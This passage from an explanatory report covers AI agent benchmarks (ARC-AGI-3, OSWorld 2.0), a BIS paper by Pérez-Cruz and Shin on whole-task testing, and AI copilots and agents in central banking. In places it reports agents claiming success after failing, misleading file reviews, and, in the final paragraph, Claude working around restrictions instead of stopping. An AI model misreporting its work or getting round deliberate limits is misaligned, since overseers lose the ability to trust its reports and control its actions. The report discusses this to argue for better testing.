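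So it's no longer true in general that agents can't experiment or adjust to the results. But the games are easier to learn from than most websites. They are deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same effect), so a failed prediction shows that the player has misunderstood something, whereas at picture 21 the button may have failed. The games also have fixed goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. A score based on moves also doesn't show whether an agent would report its result honestly.

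### Long computer tasks: OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 is closer to the form that Operator filled in. An agent carries out its 108 tasks on a real desktop system. They include submitting an expense claim and completing an application for a US visa document. Steel.dev, which tracks the results, puts the median time for a person at about 1.6 hours per task. A task requires about 318 actions on average, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld.

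Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for the checkpoints the agent reaches, while the strict score counts only tasks in which it reaches all of them. The table combines figures from Anthropic and Steel.dev.

| Model | Tester | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic (modified version) | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic (modified version) | 75.4% | 39.6% |
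| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's creators | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | The benchmark's creators | 49.5% | 13.0% |

Fable 5.1 finished 41.7% of the tasks, which account for 41.7 points of its partial score. The other 36.2 points come from the 58.3% it didn't finish, so it earned about 62% of the credit on those tasks on average. Partial work can be useful on some tasks, such as a spreadsheet that someone else can complete, but on others, such as a visa application with one wrong entry, it may be worse than none.

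Changes to the test also affect how impressive these scores are. Anthropic used the benchmark's August 2026 tasks with later corrections, including fixes to the task set-up and grading that Anthropic itself had reported to the creators. Fixing faulty tasks is reasonable, but it makes comparisons with other companies' figures unreliable. Opus 5 scored 70.6% in Anthropic's earlier test and 75.4% on the new version. That rise is nearly as large as the five-point gap between Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5, under the new conditions.

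Task length makes a large difference. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the original benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, according to R&D World (2026), but it fully completed only 20.6% of the long tasks. Allowing more steps doesn't necessarily help, since GPT-5.5's strict score stayed at 13.0% with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps.

OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks that work without internet access, but no strict score. In OpenAI's simulated timings, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right element in a screenshot. This suggests that misplaced clicks like those in Flashback are now much less common.

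Newer models score higher still. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, that model earned 89.3% of the partial credit on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the test, compared with 83.5% for Fable 5.1 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 missed about a third less credit than Fable 5.1. Anthropic lists no strict score there, so the gain could come from finishing more tasks or from getting further in tasks that still fail. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it describes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as better at using computers. The Astra scores here for ARC-AGI-3 and OSWorld are for the older model.

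## What the authors concluded about testing AI and using it in central banks

Pérez-Cruz and Shin used word games mainly to argue for a different way of testing AI, and then drew lessons for central banks.

### The case for whole-task tests

Pérez-Cruz and Shin argue that ordinary work consists of steps that contain smaller steps. Someone running an experiment, for example, has to prepare it, interpret the results and decide what to try next. People do the minor steps almost without error, and they usually recover when they slip. An exam can therefore measure a person's knowledge, since candidates seldom fail in mathematics because they typed an answer into the wrong box.

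An LLM may do the hardest part of a job well and the easy parts badly, as o1 did when it reasoned well about Wordle but misread the tiles. An employer therefore learns less about a model than about a person from the same exam score. Pérez-Cruz and Shin conclude that researchers should test models on whole tasks, an approach they call "learning to experiment".

Pérez-Cruz and Shin's main example is an online exam. In the usual test, a person gives the model one question at a time and marks its answers. In their version, the model opens the exam itself and has to work out whether a question allows several answers, whether a diagram is to scale, how to enter a formula and whether it can return to earlier questions. It also has to delete answers it has put in the wrong place, and save its work if the site requires it. The form Operator filled in was a small version of this exam. They propose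 the American SAT and bar exams, which were moving to computers, as larger versions.

They also imagine an LLM doctor. Diagnosing an illness from a written description is only part of a consultation, which also involves noticing gaps in the patient's records, ordering tests and checking for drug interactions.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows why the minor steps matter. Suppose an exam has 50 questions, and a candidate gets five wrong because they don't know the answers. If each question also involves five small steps, the candidate has 250 chances to slip. At one slip per 1,000 steps, the candidate loses a quarter of a mark on average, so the score almost entirely reflects knowledge. At one slip per 50 steps, the candidate loses about five marks, as many as they lose by not knowing answers.

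Pérez-Cruz and Shin say that people are "orders of magnitude" better at the minor steps than at the main task, but they give no measurements. They also go too far in claiming that mastering exam-style tests would bring researchers no closer to general intelligence. A model needs the main skill to do a job, even if that skill alone isn't enough. Better reasoning probably explains part of o1's lead over Sonnet at Wordle.

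Pérez-Cruz and Shin expect researchers to master any well-defined test. That would include tests of whole tasks, once someone started scoring them, and the two say they don't want their three games to become standard tests. But a model trained to pass a realistic whole-task test would at least have learned something close to the job. Such tests also reveal what partial scores can hide, as the gap between partial and strict scores on OSWorld 2.0 showed.

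Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, have since applied similar reasoning to AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) noted that models could already do many parts of the work, such as programming and creating datasets, but that it was unclear whether they could carry out a whole project. They asked agents to discover a training technique as useful as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

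This result supports testing whole projects, but a low score doesn't show that the minor steps caused the failure, because inventing a training technique is hard in itself. Researchers still need narrower tests to find the cause, which is why the two chatbot versions of Wordle were so useful.

### Two objections to whole-task tests

Pérez-Cruz and Shin consider the objection that AI doesn't need to be good at everything. AlphaFold is very useful although it only predicts protein structures. Developers could combine many specialized models under a "gatekeeper" model that sends each task to the right one. Requiring every model to handle whole tasks might only slow progress in the fields where AI could do the most good.

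They answer that the gatekeeper would have to judge the specialists' work, or at least its own choice of specialist, and would limit the whole system if it couldn't. This is a good reply, but in making it they concede that the specialists themselves may not need this ability. The gatekeeper's job may also be easier than the specialists', since checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. An ordinary program or a person could do some of the checking instead.

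The authors could have answered better by pointing out that the objection is about how to build an AI system, while their proposal is about how to test one. Researchers could give a whole task to a group of specialists and a gatekeeper, just as they could to a single model, and see whether the group worked together well enough to finish it.

They also say it is circular to argue that self-correction needs no testing because it will emerge once a model reaches general intelligence. They are right, because if general intelligence includes self-correction by definition, nobody can tell whether a model is generally intelligent without testing whether it corrects itself.

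The rest of their reply is weaker. They accept that the claim might be credible if models learned only by predicting text and other data. But developers also train models on human ratings, ratings from other AI systems and examples of good answers, so the authors think some abilities would need explicit training. It isn't clear why this follows, since the extra training might produce self-correction as a side effect, because a model that catches its mistakes will get more answers right. GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to check its own predictions in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that OpenAI says it didn't specifically target.

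Explicit training doesn't guarantee self-correction either, as the misleading file reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models showed. Both results are reasons to test for self-correction, no matter how a model is supposed to have acquired it.

### From word games to monetary policy

Pérez-Cruz and Shin think these weaknesses matter especially for monetary policy, in which central banks set interest rates and take related measures to control inflation. Some of that work is routine, such as running a set of forecasting models on fixed data. But policymakers also have to notice what they don't know, look for other indicators of economic activity or prices, and weigh the evidence as conditions change.

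These abilities matter most at turning points. The authors cite 2021, when inflation rose rapidly after the Covid shock. Policymakers had to recognise that circumstances had changed and alter course. A system that treated the data as wrong whenever its clues conflicted, as o1 did in seven Wordle games, would be a poor guide then.

The authors draw an analogy between word games and policy judgement but don't test it. No agent in their experiments saw economic data or made a forecast. Some of the failures may not carry over, since a forecasting system usually receives numbers rather than coloured tiles. Other problems could be worse. Wordle gives immediate feedback on every valid guess, and its rules never change. A central bank may wait a year or more to see what happens after a decision, and even then it can't be sure the decision was the cause.

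The example also has no human comparison. Many central bankers at first expected the 2021 rise in inflation to be temporary, so the episode shows the value of changing course in time, but not that people do so reliably.

Pérez-Cruz and Shin gave central banks narrower advice in their 2024 bulletin on the birthday puzzle. Central banks were early users of machine learning in statistics, economic analysis and bank supervision, and the authors saw no reason for them to stop. They urged caution only in economic analysis that requires rigorous reasoning, because LLMs could not yet replace people in some of that core work.

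The bulletin based its warning on the models' faulty reasoning, while the 2025 paper stressed their failure to notice faults. The later warning has held up better, because models now reason far more reliably than GPT-4 did on the altered puzzle, but agents still often report success when they have failed.

### Copilots and agents

Pérez-Cruz and Shin describe two ways central banks might use AI. In the copilot scenario, staff ask an AI tool for help and check what it produces. The tool might answer questions about the bank's internal documents, analyse data, draft reports, write code or help verify transactions. In the agent scenario, the AI operates a computer itself and takes over well-defined tasks with little supervision. They see these scenarios as the ends of a continuum, with copilots gradually becoming more independent.

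Pérez-Cruz and Shin expect copilots to be easier to adopt and immediately useful. They didn't test any, because the results would depend on the user's skill. Their preference is therefore based on the agents' failures rather than on evidence that people work well with copilots. o1's results offer some indirect support, because a person correcting the tiles o1 misread could probably have prevented many of its losses.

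The agent scenario is harder to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The authors say that central banks would need to constrain agents with prompts or fine-tune them (train them further) for particular tasks. Yet they want researchers to test AGI-aspiring LLMs, which they define as models that can potentially do any human task without such adaptation. For practical use, they in effect recommend something close to the narrow systems in the objection they had rejected.

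They also say that agents need minimal oversight, yet call human oversight crucial. Both can be true if people stop watching each step but still interpret the findings and make the important decisions. This depends on the agent reporting its work accurately, which Claude often failed to do when playing Wordle.

Two months later, Perez-Cruz and four co-authors applied the scenarios to staffing in *Artificial intelligence and human capital* (Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues, 2025). They reported that central banks were already bringing copilots into their daily work, and they thought agents could transform that work within the next decade. As examples, they suggested an agent that gathers economic data and continuously updates a forecast, and another that verifies the bank's transactions.

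Bell and colleagues expect that a central bank using copilots would mainly need to retrain its existing staff. A bank using agents would need more people who can build, supervise and maintain AI systems, and who understand the bank's objectives as well as the technology. They also warn that agents may not recover from badly formatted data or broken web links. As in Wordle, one bad entry can spoil everything that follows. People using copilots could spot such errors more easily, so a bank using agents would need data engineers to keep its data clean.

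Central banks may struggle to hire these specialists. In a May 2024 survey of 52 central banks, almost 90% said recruitment had become harder over the previous five years. Legal or regulatory limits on hiring affected 58% of the banks, including 43% that had citizenship requirements.

Bell and colleagues cite the working paper for "mixed results in tasks such as booking a flight and arranging itineraries", but the paper contains no such tests. Its mixed results came from games and an online form, so the citation makes the evidence look closer to office work than it was.

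### An AI agent as cash manager

*AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a BIS working paper from November 2025, tested a task closer to financial work and reached a more favourable conclusion. Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked whether an LLM could help a commercial bank manage the money it uses for large payments to other banks. These payments settle one at a time, as they are made. A cash manager has to delay payments or borrow if the bank holds too little money, but holding too much ties up funds that have a cost.

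Aldasoro and Desai described three situations to OpenAI's o3 model and asked what it would do. They ran each prompt ten times, each time in a new session.

| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may come next. | Delay both payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10 and payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
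| The bank must choose how much to set aside. It owes $5 now and has a 90% chance of owing $10 next. In each period it has a 99% chance of receiving $5. | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

The model was also consistent when Pérez-Cruz and Shin changed the first situation. It still delayed both payments in all ten runs when the chance of an urgent payment fell to 0.5%, and in seven of ten at 0.1%. Replacing "urgent" with words such as "important", or raising the amounts to billions of dollars, made no difference.

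These figures measure consistency and don't show whether the decisions were correct. In the first situation, the prompt gives no cost for delaying the small payments, so nobody can tell how much caution is too much. Holding back two certain payments because of a one-in-200 chance of an urgent one might well be a mistake.

The usual answer to the second situation is questionable even on the information given. Sending the $1 payment leaves the bank with $9, and sending the $2 payment leaves it with $8. Either way, it can make the urgent payment only if the expected $2 arrives. Sending the smaller payment therefore doesn't improve the chance of covering the urgent one, though it does leave a smaller gap if the money fails to come. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the decision is "not fully optimal", but the model made it in nine runs out of ten.

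In the third situation, $5 is a sensible choice because the bank expects to pay out $15 and receive $10. But the summary of the model's reasoning gives a probability of 0.00045, or about one in 2,200, that both incoming payments fail and the bank has to borrow. This understates the risk of borrowing, because the bank would run short if either incoming payment failed and the urgent payment came due, which has a probability of about 1.8%. The choice is still sensible despite this error, because setting aside more would cost more than the risk justifies. A correct answer can therefore hide faulty reasoning, as it did in GPT-4's third attempt at the altered birthday puzzle.

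By Perez-Cruz and Shin's standard, these prompts test only the main skill of the job. The model received all the relevant facts in a few sentences, made one decision and never saw the consequences. It had nothing to look up and no earlier mistake to fix. The results are an encouraging sign that a model could advise a cash manager, but they don't contradict the earlier findings about agents.

Aldasoro and Desai also ran a test closer to a whole task. They gave ChatGPT's agent mode a Google form with multiple-choice questions about cash management, and it opened and completed the form in one go. They describe the answers as logically consistent but give no score, so the result can't be compared with Operator's five errors.

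The last questions involved suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human intervention, as a bank would want. But the questions asked it whether to process, defer, verify or flag the payments, which reminded it that something might be wrong. An agent working through a real queue would have to question the payments without that prompt.

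### Who does the work, and who checks it

Pérez-Cruz and Shin wrote that the copilot approach was "likely to be more straightforward", a weaker claim than that copilots would dominate. Bell and colleagues were more definite, and placed copilots in the present and the main effects of agents in the coming decade. Evidence from software development in 2026 suggests that agents can take over much of the work sooner than that, while people still direct and check it.

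Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents opened more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, normally reviewed before it takes effect. An agent that writes one does far more than the copilots of 2025, but it doesn't necessarily decide whether the change is accepted.

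AI companies' research shows a similar division. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

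Google DeepMind found in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. The next month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

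Perez-Cruz and Shin also argued in their 2025 paper that a model must be able to assess, criticise and correct itself before it can improve itself. This may still be right if they meant improvement without human help. But AI can evidently help improve AI before it can reliably do these things, as long as people supply some of the missing judgement.

Central banks may adopt AI more slowly than software companies. Programmers can often test whether new code works, but there is no equivalent test for an interest-rate decision. Bell and colleagues also expect central banks to be more cautious than private firms because central banks are less willing to take risks and have to consult more widely.

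More capable agents can also be too persistent. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude, during evaluations and internal use, had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping, whereas in the 2025 Wordle games it got stuck on invalid words. Persistence helps when an obstacle is accidental, such as a button that doesn't respond, but is dangerous when the obstacle is deliberate, such as a limit on the size of a payment. A whole-task test for a central bank would therefore need some tasks that the agent should refuse to finish.
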